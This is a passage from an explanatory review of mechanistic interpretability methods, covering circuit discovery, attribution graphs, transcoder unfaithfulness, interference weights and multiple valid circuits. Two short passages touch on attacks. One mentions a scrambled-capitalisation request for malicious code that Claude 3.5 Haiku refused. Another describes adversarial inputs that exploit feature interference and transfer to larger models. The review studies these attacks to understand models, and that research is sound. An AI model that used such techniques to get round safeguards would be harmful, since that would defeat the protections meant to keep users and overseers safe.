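However, ACDC's results depend heavily on its settings. On two tiny transformers whose algorithms were known in advance, it did badly when it replaced activations with ones from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it set them to zero. In another task, the order in which it tested the edges affected the result. ACDC also tends to miss parts that work against the right answer. On the indirect-object task, for example, it didn't recover the negative name movers when the researchers used the logit difference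 as the score. An arrow may therefore be missing because of the chosen score, even though the network uses that connection.

ACDC also has to run the model again for every edge it tests. A much faster method, edge attribution patching, comes from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. It estimates what patching would do without doing it:

estimated change in score = (corrupted activation − normal activation) × gradient

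The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the activation changes slightly from its normal value. Running the model once on each of the two prompts gives all the activations, and one backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives all the gradients. These three passes are enough to estimate the effect of every edge.

The estimate is exact only if the score changes at a constant rate. Suppose the score is ReLU(e − 1), where e is the activation on an edge. If e is normally 3 and the corrupted value is 0, the score falls by 2, from 2 to 0. The gradient at 3 is 1, so the method estimates a fall of 3. If the normal value is 0.5 and the corrupted value is 3, the score rises from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 0.5 is 0, so the method estimates no change and would leave the edge out of the diagram.

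Such errors turned out to be common. On a task about documenting Python code, the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects and were typically about twice their size. Yet on two of three tasks, edge attribution patching came closer than ACDC to the circuits that people had found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains that choosing edges depends more on their ranking than on the exact size of their effects. Syed and colleagues suggest using the fast method to discard most edges and ACDC to test the rest. They also warn that the circuits people found are an imperfect standard, so matching them is limited evidence. A later version of the method averages the gradient at several points between the normal and corrupted values, which would fix the errors in both examples above.

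Another approach is to learn which edges to keep. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) gives each edge an adjustable number between 0 and 1, called a mask. A mask of 1 keeps the normal activation, a mask of 0 uses a replacement activation, and values in between mix the two. If the normal activation is 5 and the replacement is 0, a mask of 0.8 gives 4. Training adjusts all the masks together to keep the model's behaviour while turning off as many edges as possible.

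This method perfectly recovered two known circuits and worked on CodeLlama-13B, which is about 100 times as large as the models that automated methods usually handle. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the circuits it found in GPT-2 had less than half as many edges as those from ACDC or edge attribution patching, but reproduced the model's behaviour equally well. Barez and colleagues caution that the training adds randomness and depends on settings such as the learning rate, which can make the circuit less reliable.

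Even a good search rarely produces an ideal circuit. A circuit is necessary for a behaviour if removing it harms the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour with the rest of the network neutralised. Barez and colleagues say that circuits are rarely necessary, sufficient and sparse all at once, and that they typically explain 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour.

### From components to features

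When the boxes are whole components, researchers need separate experiments, like those of Wang and colleagues, to find out what passes along an arrow. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced sparse feature circuits, in which the boxes are features from sparse autoencoders. They still measure effects by intervention, using gradients to approximate the results more quickly, so their method connects the older component diagrams to the newer ones made of features.

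MLP layers are still difficult because a gradient through their neurons is only an approximation. Transcoders avoid the approximation by replacing the neurons with features that feed each other directly. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) uses them to split each connection into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't. Attribution graphs use the same split. The paper applies the method to models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and revisits the GPT-2 circuit for numbers above 17.

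### How an attribution graph is built

Ameisen and colleagues start from a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder stands in for the MLP layers. Since this model often gives a different answer from the original, they correct it separately for each prompt. If an MLP layer outputs (3, 1) and the transcoder outputs (2.6, 1.1), they add the difference, (0.4, −0.1), as a fixed correction, which appears in the graph as an error node. The node has outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains it.

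They also freeze each attention head's attention pattern and the rescaling of the residual stream at their values from the original model's run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the features are right.

With attention frozen, the direct effect of one feature on another is simple to calculate:

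edge from s to t = activation of s × virtual weight from s to t

The virtual weight sums all the routes from s's output vectors to t's input weights through the residual stream and the frozen heads, but not through other features. In an invented example, a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4, and an attention head at a later position puts half its attention on "Dallas". With full attention, the head would pass 0.6 units to a "Texas" feature for each unit of "Dallas". If this is the only route, the virtual weight is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, and the edge is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2.

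A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. If "Texas" also receives 0.5 from the word "state" and 0.3 from an error node, its total input is 2, and the error node supplied 15% of it. Effects measured by patching don't generally add up like this. For example, if either of two heads can do a job, removing just one may have no effect.

### Making the graph readable

With around a hundred features active at each token position, even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes with the most influence on the output. To measure influence, they divide the absolute value of each edge into a node by the total for all edges into that node. A path's strength is the product of these shares along it, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output, direct and indirect.

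Suppose "Austin" gets 75% of its input from "Texas" and 25% from "Dallas", while "Texas" gets half of its input from "Dallas". The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625. Counting only the direct edge would give 0.25, which might be too low for "Dallas" to appear in the diagram.

Choosing how much influence to keep is a compromise, as the figures for a prompt about an acronym show:

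| Share of influence kept | Nodes left | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from nodes in the graph rather than from errors or deleted nodes. With the default setting, pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and 99.8% of the edges.

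A pruned graph can still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges, so researchers group related features by hand into "supernodes". In the acronym prompt, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers put them in one supernode because they affect the same later nodes and only the word's first letter matters for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed. The simplified diagrams in their papers therefore depend partly on what the researchers judged relevant.

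### Dallas, Texas, Austin

The best-known attribution graph comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

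In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". Direct edges also run from "Dallas" to "Austin". The "Texas" box is a supernode, a group of features, and one of them responds mainly to law and government in Texas, which has little to do with this question.

Lindsey and colleagues then tested the graph on the original model and found the effects expected from the two-step route. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely affected the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

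They also replaced the middle step. They identified the features for California using a similar prompt about Oakland. When they suppressed the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The prompt still contained "Dallas", so a memorised link between Dallas and Austin can't explain the new answer. Later parts of the model evidently use information about the state to choose a capital. The experiment doesn't show how much the original answer depended on that information, since the memorised link could have contributed too.

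Similar swaps worked with other places, although some that were not US states needed a stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues think these places may fit less naturally into this circuit.

### How strong are these tests?

The strength of the evidence depends on which part of a graph an intervention tests. Ameisen and colleagues hold the MLP outputs fixed over a chosen range of layers, so that an intervention can't have knock-on effects there. Within that range, one feature's direct effect on another follows from the weights used to draw the arrow, so confirming it proves little. Effects beyond that range, and especially changes in the model's answer, could differ from the graph's predictions. The answer "Sacramento" is therefore much better evidence than a weakened "Texas" box.

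Researchers also often do more than switch a feature off. They may have to reverse its activation or scale it up several times over to change the answer, probably because the chosen features carry only part of the relevant information. They usually try several ranges of layers and report the one with the largest effect. These choices are reasonable for testing whether a mechanism exists, but they don't show that the arrows in the diagram have the right thickness.

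An arithmetic example shows where the predictions work and where they fail. To add 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one group of features for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit, including one that responds when the numbers end in 6 and 9. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as predicted from the graph, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. The same reasoning would suggest that suppressing "ends in 9" gives 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91.

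In a broader check on 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature in turn and measured the change in later features. The size of the change had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph, where 1 would mean the same order. In a separate test, they disturbed the original and corrected models in the same way. The two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later but diverged much more over several layers, so short chains of arrows deserve more trust than long ones.

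### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples come from that quarter, and they still capture only a small part of what the model does. Without corrections, the replacement model for a smaller, 18-layer model matched its next token on only half of the test prompts. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

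Error nodes can hide the part of a computation that researchers most want to see. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused when someone used scrambled capital and lower-case letters to ask for malicious code. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had triggered the refusal. The method works less well on unusual prompts like this because they differ from the text used to train the transcoder.

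The graphs also show only active features, although an inactive one can be just as important. Claude has features for being unable to answer a question. They are active by default, and familiar names suppress them. If a familiar name wrongly switches them off, the model may invent an answer, and the standard graph for that answer omits these features because they are inactive. Researchers found them by comparing pairs of prompts, one with a familiar name such as Michael Jordan and one with an invented name such as Michael Batkin, and looking at features active on at least one prompt in each pair. The graphs also don't explain why an attention head attended to a particular word, because the attention patterns are frozen.

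Feature splitting makes it hard to tell whether two prompts share a mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues chose twelve prompts that Claude completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Two graphs can therefore contain different features for the same step, and researchers must again use their judgement to group those features into one supernode. Labels can also be wrong. The researchers first thought that the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 represented any sum ending in 5.

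### Checks by other researchers

Outside researchers can't repeat the Dallas experiment on Claude itself, because Anthropic hasn't released its weights. They can make the same kind of graph for open models with the *circuit-tracer* library, or explore graphs interactively on Neuronpedia. Training a cross-layer transcoder takes the most computing time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip for Google's Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, and about 3,800 hours for the version with 9 billion.

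With open models, researchers can also compare the method's results with circuits found in other ways. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* uses the task of completing a range of years because researchers had already partly worked out the mechanism. Without a known circuit for comparison, it is hard to tell whether an unexpected arrow is a discovery or an error.

### The right output by a different mechanism

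Better reconstruction would reduce the error nodes but might not make the arrows correct. A transcoder can match an MLP layer's outputs without computing them in the same way, just as two programs can sort the same list by different methods. Olah (2025) gives a simple, easily checked example in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, which he describes as an informal, preliminary note.

The original network computes the absolute value of each input separately, using the exact two-neuron solution, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

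A transcoder trained on varied inputs learned almost exactly these features. Olah then repeated one input many times in the training data, with its first three values set to 1 and the rest set to 0. The original network processes this input like any other, but the transcoder learned a special feature for it.

The sparsity penalty explains why. Handling the three values separately takes three features, but a single feature for the whole pattern can produce the same output with a lower penalty. In a simplified version, this feature's activation is ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2), and it adds that amount to each of the first three outputs. For the repeated input, the activation is 3 − 2 = 1, so the outputs are 1, 1 and 1, which match the input exactly.

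The transcoder and the original network give different outputs when only one input changes. If x₁ falls to 0.9, the original network's outputs are 0.9, 1 and 1. The special feature's activation also falls to 0.9, so all three of the transcoder's outputs become 0.9. A diagram of the transcoder would have arrows from the first input to the second and third outputs, although the original network has no such connections. Researchers would miss this error if they tested the transcoder only on the repeated input, but they would find it by changing an input in the original network.

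In Olah's experiments, special features formed when the input was repeated often enough and the sparsity penalty was strong enough. More repetition could make up for a weaker penalty, and vice versa. Even 5% repetition could be enough, and real training data contains plenty of repeated text. A language model may also memorise such text itself, in which case a special feature would be accurate, but a low reconstruction error doesn't show whether the model has done so.

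One possible remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the layer's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the inputs. In the example, changing x₁ should affect only the first output, so the special feature would get an extra penalty. This removed the feature from Olah's toy model, although some other features were still slightly off. He doesn't recommend forcing a perfect match in real models, because if features share neurons, some of those responses are side effects of superposition that a good transcoder shouldn't reproduce.

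Cross-layer transcoders can also hide intermediate steps, because their features can write to many layers at once. Suppose a model turns "Dallas" into "Texas" in one layer and "Texas" into "Austin" in a later one. A transcoder could reproduce this with a single "Dallas" feature that writes "Texas" to the earlier layer and "Austin" to the later one. The sparsity penalty favours this solution because it takes one active feature instead of two, but the diagram would then show "Dallas" leading directly to "Austin" rather than through "Texas".

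*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model that computes logical functions using a known circuit. The transcoder replaced a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step connections that gave the same result. This is only a toy model, and the researchers say they are working on more cases, but Ameisen and colleagues had already seen something similar in a language model. When they asked for the country whose capital is Copenhagen, a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features repeatedly reinforcing each other. The cross-layer version left out this exchange. On average, its paths from input to output had 2.3 steps instead of 3.7, which makes the graph easier to read but may make it less accurate.

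This kind of error can't easily explain the "Texas" step in the Dallas graph, because it removes middle steps rather than adding them, and because swapping Texas for California changed the original model's answer. The direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin" are less certain. They could be a real shortcut in Claude or steps that the transcoder merged.

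## Does a strong connection mean the network uses it?

Features in a transformer share the narrow residual stream, so each useful connection creates weaker connections between other features as a side effect. These weaker connections can add up to large weights that never improve the network's output. Researchers call these interference weights.

### How connections overlap

Olah introduced the underlying idea, weight superposition, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*. He starts with the ideal weights, which a network would have if every feature had its own dimension. If features share dimensions, the connections between them must share room too. An ideal weight from feature A to feature B then also contributes to the virtual weight between any other two features, C and D:

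contribution to C → D = ideal weight of A → B × overlap of A and C × overlap of B and D

Suppose a model has a useful connection of strength 2 from "Paris" to "France". If the direction for "piano" overlaps with "Paris" by 0.3, and "flour" overlaps with "France" by 0.5, the model also has a connection of 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.3 from "piano" to "flour", even if nothing in the training data links the two.

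Overlaps in a large model are usually much smaller, but every pair of features receives contributions from all the useful connections. If a thousand connections each contribute 0.02 with a random sign, the total is typically about 0.6. Among millions of pairs, a few will by chance have totals several times as large, and these will appear near the top when a researcher sorts connections by size.

### A toy model with known connections

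Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) wrote *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* as an informal note and have low confidence in its claims. They returned to the toy network that compresses a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs it. Each feature should affect only its own output, so the ideal weight is 1 from a feature to itself and 0 between different features.

Their network had 100 features, each active 2% of the time, and 20 dimensions. It stores 2,000 weights, but multiplying them out gives 10,000 virtual weights, one for each pair of input and output. Only 100 of these are wanted. The other 9,900 can't all be zero, because 100 directions in 20 dimensions can't all be perpendicular. The overlaps of 0.309 and −0.809 in the five-feature pentagon were interference weights of this kind.

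The note defines interference in two ways. The first is the difference between a weight and its ideal value. Under the second, a weight is interference if removing it lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. A weight of 0.8 that should be 1 contains −0.2 of interference under the first definition but is entirely useful under the second, because removing it would increase the loss.

Both definitions take a lot of computation to apply to a real model. Finding the ideal weights would require training a separate weight for every pair of features, and the loss definition requires testing every pair separately. With 30 million features, there are 900 trillion pairs.

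Observed weights are also not always a simple sum of ideal ones. Suppose a network stores two features in one dimension, one as a positive number and the other as a negative one, and has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles both features. If each feature contributed its own weight of 2, the total would be 4, and both results would be twice as large as they should be. The overlap is helpful here, which Olah had already suggested was possible for weights. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) describes a similar benefit for features that tend to occur together, whose overlap can reinforce the signal. A weight that arises from overlap may therefore be useful.

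Another way to tell the weights apart is to train the toy network twice from different random starts. Olah and colleagues did this and plotted each weight from one run against the same weight from the other. The 100 wanted weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the interference weights in one run were unrelated to those in the other. With longer training, the wanted weights agreed perfectly, and the interference weights became more regular but still didn't agree. Bricken and colleagues had made a similar plot for a one-layer language model in 2023, one of the first hints that real models have interference weights.

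In this toy network, the wanted weights are also larger than most others, so ignoring small weights would work fairly well. It would not have worked for the base64 feature in the one-layer language model, because that feature's useful and useless connections overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced that overlap with a harder task, in which 128 features pass through 16 dimensions and each output depends on a random selection of inputs. About 200 of the 16,384 possible connections are real, but some of these are weak, so no cut-off separates the real connections from interference.

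Arora, Acharya and colleagues (*Matryoshka attribution*, 2026) rebuilt the harder network, although they matched its behaviour reliably only when they held fixed the weights that compress the inputs. They then trained a score for each virtual weight by repeatedly keeping different numbers of top-scoring weights and measuring the loss. This separated real connections from interference much better than the quick measures in the 2025 note. Keeping only the top-scoring weights even gave a lower loss than using the full network. However, the method learns one score per connection, which is easy for 16,384 connections but infeasible for 900 trillion.

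### From "IN" to "utions"

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in a language model small enough that they could test connections one at a time. The model is a one-layer transformer with a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters, trained on English text and code. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and added a correction for the transcoder's errors. They then multiplied out the matrices to get a single number for each connection.

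The model knows 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions in the text, and has four attention heads. The transcoder has 4,096 features. These sizes determine how many virtual weights there are of each kind:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Current token or position to next token | 21 million |
| Current token or position to feature | 21 million |
| Feature to next token | 17 million |
| Earlier token or position, through a head, to next token | 84 million |
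| Earlier token or position, through a head, to feature | 84 million |
| Pairs that determine where a head attends | 105 million |

There are about 331 million of these weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. The expanded model gives exactly the same outputs as the original, but training could not set all these weights separately.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the result with the word "ACETYLCHOLINE". When the text so far ends in the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". Information reaches the output by three routes: directly from the current token, through attention, and through the MLP layer. The highest-scoring token is " Mrs" for the direct route, "ely" for attention and "ATION" for the MLP layer. "E" wins when the scores are added because all three routes score it fairly highly. In simplified numbers, if each route gives "E" a score of 3, its own top token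 5 and the other two routes' top tokens −1, then "E" totals 9 and each top token totals only 3.

The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to a possible next token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training set. This connection can only make a wrong token more likely, so nothing in training would have favored a large weight if it could have been set independently of the others. Mislabelled features can't explain the result, because both ends of the connection are tokens.

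### Effectiveness and helpfulness

To find such weights systematically, Turner and colleagues measure two things. Effectiveness is how much a weight changes the model's predictions, whether for better or worse. It estimates the KL divergence between the predictions with and without the weight. For a weight w that leads directly to a possible next token, the formula is

effectiveness = ½ × w² × average of s²p(1 − p)

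Here s is the activation of the source, and p is the probability the model assigns to the target token. For a weight from the current token, s is 1 when that token is present and 0 otherwise.

Suppose "IN" makes up one token in a thousand. Its weight to "utions" is 4, but other routes push the probability of "utions" down to 0.00002, so the effectiveness is ½ × 16 × 0.001 × 0.00002, or about 0.00000016. Its weight to "E" is only 2, but the probability of "E" is 0.1, so the effectiveness is ½ × 4 × 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.00018. The weight to "E" is half as large but more than a thousand times as effective. In the real model, the "utions" weight is also about a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from "IN".

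Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when researchers remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. If the source is a token that is present, the change in loss is

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−w))) + w if the target comes next

ln(1 − p(1 − e^(−w))) if it doesn't

For example, a weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 gives a change of 0.865 when that token comes next and −0.135 when it doesn't, so the weight helps on average if the token comes next more than 13.5% of the time. The "utions" weight is harmful because that token never comes next, so the change is always negative.

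Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so finding out which effect is larger can take a very large amount of text. Turner and colleagues calculated effectiveness for every virtual weight over about 537 million tokens, but they measured helpfulness only for selected weights and random samples, using up to a billion tokens for each estimate.

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second. The other top weights also lead to capitalised endings that make sense after "IN", and "utions" drops far down the list.

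### What the largest weights can hide

Large weights sometimes do belong to the connections the network uses. One transcoder feature for Chinese text has its largest positive weights to the East Asian full stop and to the first bytes of Chinese characters, and its largest negative weights to pieces of European words. Sorting by effectiveness instead of weight barely changes this list.

One feature responds mainly to the ends of French words, but its largest weights lead to Arabic-script tokens. These weights are ineffective or harmful. Sorting by effectiveness moves them down the list, but other harmful weights remain mixed with helpful ones near the top, because effectiveness doesn't measure whether a change improves the prediction.

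Another feature is strongly active only on newlines, mostly in repeated declarations in computer code. Its largest positive inputs come from positions in the text, but positions affect it both directly and through attention, and the two effects nearly cancel. Their net effect never supplies more than about 30% of the input the feature needs to become active, so a diagram of its largest positive inputs would overstate how much the feature depends on position.

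The useful signal comes through attention, from nearby pieces of code such as "public" and ");". Spaces and other blank tokens receive about the same signal, but their direct weights to the feature are strongly negative. Suppose the signal is 5 and the threshold is 4. A direct weight of −3 leaves a space at 2, below the threshold, while a direct weight of 0.2 brings a newline to 5.2. The most important direct weights are the negative ones that keep the feature off. The newline's positive weight is so small that a diagram of the largest weights would omit it.

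### How many connections are useful?

Turner and colleagues then removed weights throughout the model, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss in nats on text they had not used for training. A rise of 0.01 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1% less probability on average, so a probability of 0.40 might fall to 0.396.

| Weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss |
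|---|---|---|
| 45% | 182 million | 0.0001 nats |
| 70% | 99 million | 0.011 nats |
| 85% | 50 million | 0.070 nats |

The rise is small compared with the 4.94 nats by which the complete model beats random guessing. Removing the smallest weights instead of the least effective ones does much more damage. So most of the connections one could draw from the weights hardly matter, but the remaining 15% still outnumber the original model's parameters by 17 to 1. The model performs badly when only 1% are left, which is about as many connections as the original model has parameters.

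A better way of choosing weights might not make the diagram much smaller. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, which is weak evidence by itself because random errors would make about half of a set of useless weights look helpful. But tens of percent were still helpful when the researchers counted only weights whose effect they could distinguish from zero. In the full model, that would be tens of millions of connections.

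Most of these weights help very little. From the sample, the researchers estimate that about 2.4% of the weights (8 million) provide 90% of the total benefit, and that 13.6% (45 million) provide 99%. They made these estimates by adding up the effects of removing weights one at a time. Removing many together could have a different effect, for instance if two weights do the same job and either one is enough.

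In a separate sample of 1,111 weights, chosen to include more of the extremes, all the most effective weights were helpful. In each of the six kinds of connection, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Harmful weights were common only in the middle of the range, where they were mixed with helpful ones. An arrow drawn because its weight is very effective is therefore probably useful, but one drawn because its virtual weight is large may not be.

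### One prompt or the whole network

Interference is a much smaller problem in an attribution graph because the graph contains only the features active on a single prompt. If "piano" and "flour" are never active together, the connection between them never appears, however large it is. Avoiding interference weights was one of the main reasons Anthropic's researchers developed these graphs.

Some interference remains, because features that are active together can have accidental connections. But these connections affect the calculation on that prompt, so an accurate graph should show them. There are also far fewer possible arrows. Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an average of 235 active features per token, which makes about 27,000 pairs at each position instead of 900 trillion.

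A graph for one prompt is little help in understanding others. A diagram of the whole network would ideally cover every input, including untried ones. Ameisen and colleagues calculated the virtual weights for such a diagram. They added up a source feature's output vectors for all the layers before the target, then measured how far the sum lies along the target's input direction. In their 18-layer model, many of the strongest connections to a feature for naming a game had no obvious link to games. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many pairs of features connected by a virtual weight were never active together across millions of tokens.

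One remedy is to multiply each virtual weight by the source's average activation, counting that activation as zero on tokens where the target is inactive. A weight of 5 between two features that are never active together then scores 0. Suppose a weight of 0.5 joins two features that are active together on one token in a hundred, and the source's activation on those tokens is 4. Its score is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02, so it ranks higher. A variant that gives more importance to tokens where the target is strongly active produced a much more sensible list of features connected to the game feature, including one for ultimate frisbee. But it also gave high scores to some connections with tiny virtual weights because their features were often active together.

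This remedy fails for inhibition. If one feature always switches another off, the two are never active together, so their connection scores 0, the same as interference. In Claude, features for familiar names inhibit features for being unable to answer. A diagram based on joint activity could therefore omit the connection that explains why Claude answers a question instead of saying it can't.

Turner and colleagues avoid this by calculating what the target's activation would be without the weight. Suppose a feature with a threshold of 1 receives 3 from other sources and −4 from an inhibiting one. Its total input is −1, so it is inactive. Without the inhibition, its input would be 3 and it would be active, so the method counts the weight as having an effect. But in a large model, calculating this and measuring helpfulness would both take too much computation for most kinds of connection.

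Researchers can also restrict the diagram to one subject. Ameisen and colleagues drew the connections among 2,931 features that were prominent in two-digit addition in the 18-layer model, and could explain most of them. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9, or in 7 and 8, feed features for answers that end in 5. Such a diagram is more general than a diagram of a single sum, but researchers must be able to specify the limits of the subject in advance. The virtual weights also omit connections through attention heads, whose strength changes with the text.

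### Looking for a better basis

Turner and colleagues suspect that no way of scoring the weights will produce a much smaller diagram as long as the nodes are individual tokens and transcoder features. They hope to find a better basis, a different set of nodes that describes the same computation. Suppose any of 1,000 tokens can end a word and any of 1,000 others can begin the next. A diagram that links them directly needs a million arrows, all of them useful. Adding one node for "a word has just ended" reduces that to 2,000.

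They suggest grouping tokens by language or part of speech, but haven't built such a basis. Their measures could help researchers recognise one, because only a few of its virtual weights should be useful and the rest ineffective or harmful. A shorter list of weights would still not be a full explanation, because the scores for different tokens compete, as they do after "ACETYLCHOLIN".

Parameter decomposition is another possible source of better nodes. Shi and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether it separates useful connections from interference in a network where the right answer is known. Turner and colleagues expect the parts this method finds to have their own interference weights when those parts communicate through the residual stream.

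### Is interference safe to ignore?

If interference weights are just noise, safety researchers could ignore them and study only the connections that training selected for. Olah and colleagues think this is probably right for alignment, or at least that interference matters less there than real connections do. But they are not fully convinced, and they write that this may be "the pivotal question" for whether anyone can analyse a whole network this way.

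The main reason for doubt is that researchers measure effectiveness and helpfulness on ordinary text. A weight of 4 multiplies the odds of its target token by about 55. This makes no practical difference if other routes hold the token's probability near zero, but in an unusual context where the token would otherwise have a 1% chance, the same weight raises it to about 36%. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) argues that attackers can exploit interference by designing inputs that activate combinations of features never found in natural data. A diagram without interference weights would omit the connections that make such an attack work.

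Interference may also be less random than the toy networks suggest. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong and colleagues (2026) found counterintuitive interference patterns shared by two small language models. They used these patterns to change the behaviour of larger models, including the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, in predictable ways without access to the models' internals. In the toy networks, agreement between two training runs was a sign that a connection was real. If language models share some of their interference, researchers using that test could mistake it for useful structure, and an attack developed on one model might work on another.

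## Is there only one correct diagram of a behaviour?

Researchers usually judge a circuit by how well it reproduces the model's behaviour. For the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose between "John" and "Mary", this test couldn't distinguish the full diagram from a simpler one that omitted several heads. Researchers have since searched for alternative diagrams that reproduce a behaviour about equally well, and have found a large number.

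### Every circuit in a tiny network

In statistics, a model is identifiable if enough data would determine the values of its parameters. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, borrowed this idea to ask whether the usual tests of a circuit narrow the possible explanations to one. A large network has too many possible circuits to check, so they trained a very small network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output.

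They ran every possible circuit in this network by itself, and 85 always gave the right answer. For each of the 85, they then looked for ways to read the neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the activations. They found 45,543 valid readings in all, an average of 536 per circuit.

A hypothetical circuit shows how two readings can both fit. Its first hidden neuron computes A + B, and its second computes ReLU(A + B − 0.5). Its output is three times the first neuron's value minus four times the second's.

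| Inputs | First neuron | Second neuron | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One 0, one 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Each neuron has a low, a middle and a high activation. The neuron is an OR gate if the middle activation counts as "on", and an AND gate if it counts as "off". Labelling the first neuron OR and the second AND gives a correct account of XOR, in which the output is on when OR is on and AND is off. Swapping the labels also gives a correct account.

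A stricter test, the interchange intervention, checks whether the explanation predicts the result of activation patching. In the example, a researcher could copy the first neuron's activation of 2 from the run with both inputs on into a run with one input on. The output rises from 1 to 6 − 2 = 4, which still counts as on. This matches the OR reading of the first neuron, under which it was already on and the output should stay on. Under the AND reading, the patch switches the neuron on and the output should go off, so the test rules out that reading.

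Often, more than one diagram of the same behaviour passes the interchange test. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 ways to build XOR from simple gates and searched their network for two of them: "OR but not AND", and "A without B, or B without A". Both passed the test perfectly, in 159 different places in the network.

Every network with a valid circuit reading had more than one. Among these networks, the median number of readings rose from 38 to 910,000 as the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five.

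The implications for language models are less clear. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations for their behaviour, at least up to four gates, presumably because they had less spare capacity. A language model does thousands of things with the same weights, so it may have fewer alternatives for each behaviour than a network that computes only XOR. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

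### Two circuits with few connections in common

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits for the same behaviour in GPT-2 small itself. Their method learns which edges to keep, as edge pruning does, but the circuit has to work with every other edge set to zero. They call such a circuit a sheaf. After finding one, they searched again with a penalty on reusing its edges.

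For the task with "John" and "Mary", Chen and colleagues found two circuits that chose the right name on every prompt. One has 1,158 edges and the other 1,289, out of about 32,500 in the model. The two circuits share 96 edges, which is 4.1% of the edges that appear in either. Chen and colleagues describe this as close to chance, though two random sets of those sizes would share only about 46. On eight other tasks, involving grammar and computer code, the overlap was between 5% and 11%. When they ran the search 20 times on the name task, only 11 edges appeared in all 20 circuits.

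The penalty produces some of this difference. Without it, two circuits from different random seeds overlapped by 18.5% on the same task. The two low-overlap circuits also differ less in their nodes (the boxes) than in their connections (the arrows), with 64% of their nodes in common. But each circuit uses around 70% of the model's nodes, and two random sets of that size would share about 54%.

The circuits are also less independent than they look. When the researchers removed either one from the full model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing between two names, even though removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second one's edges in place. Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are active during normal operation, but their tests show only that each can produce the answer when the rest of the model is switched off.

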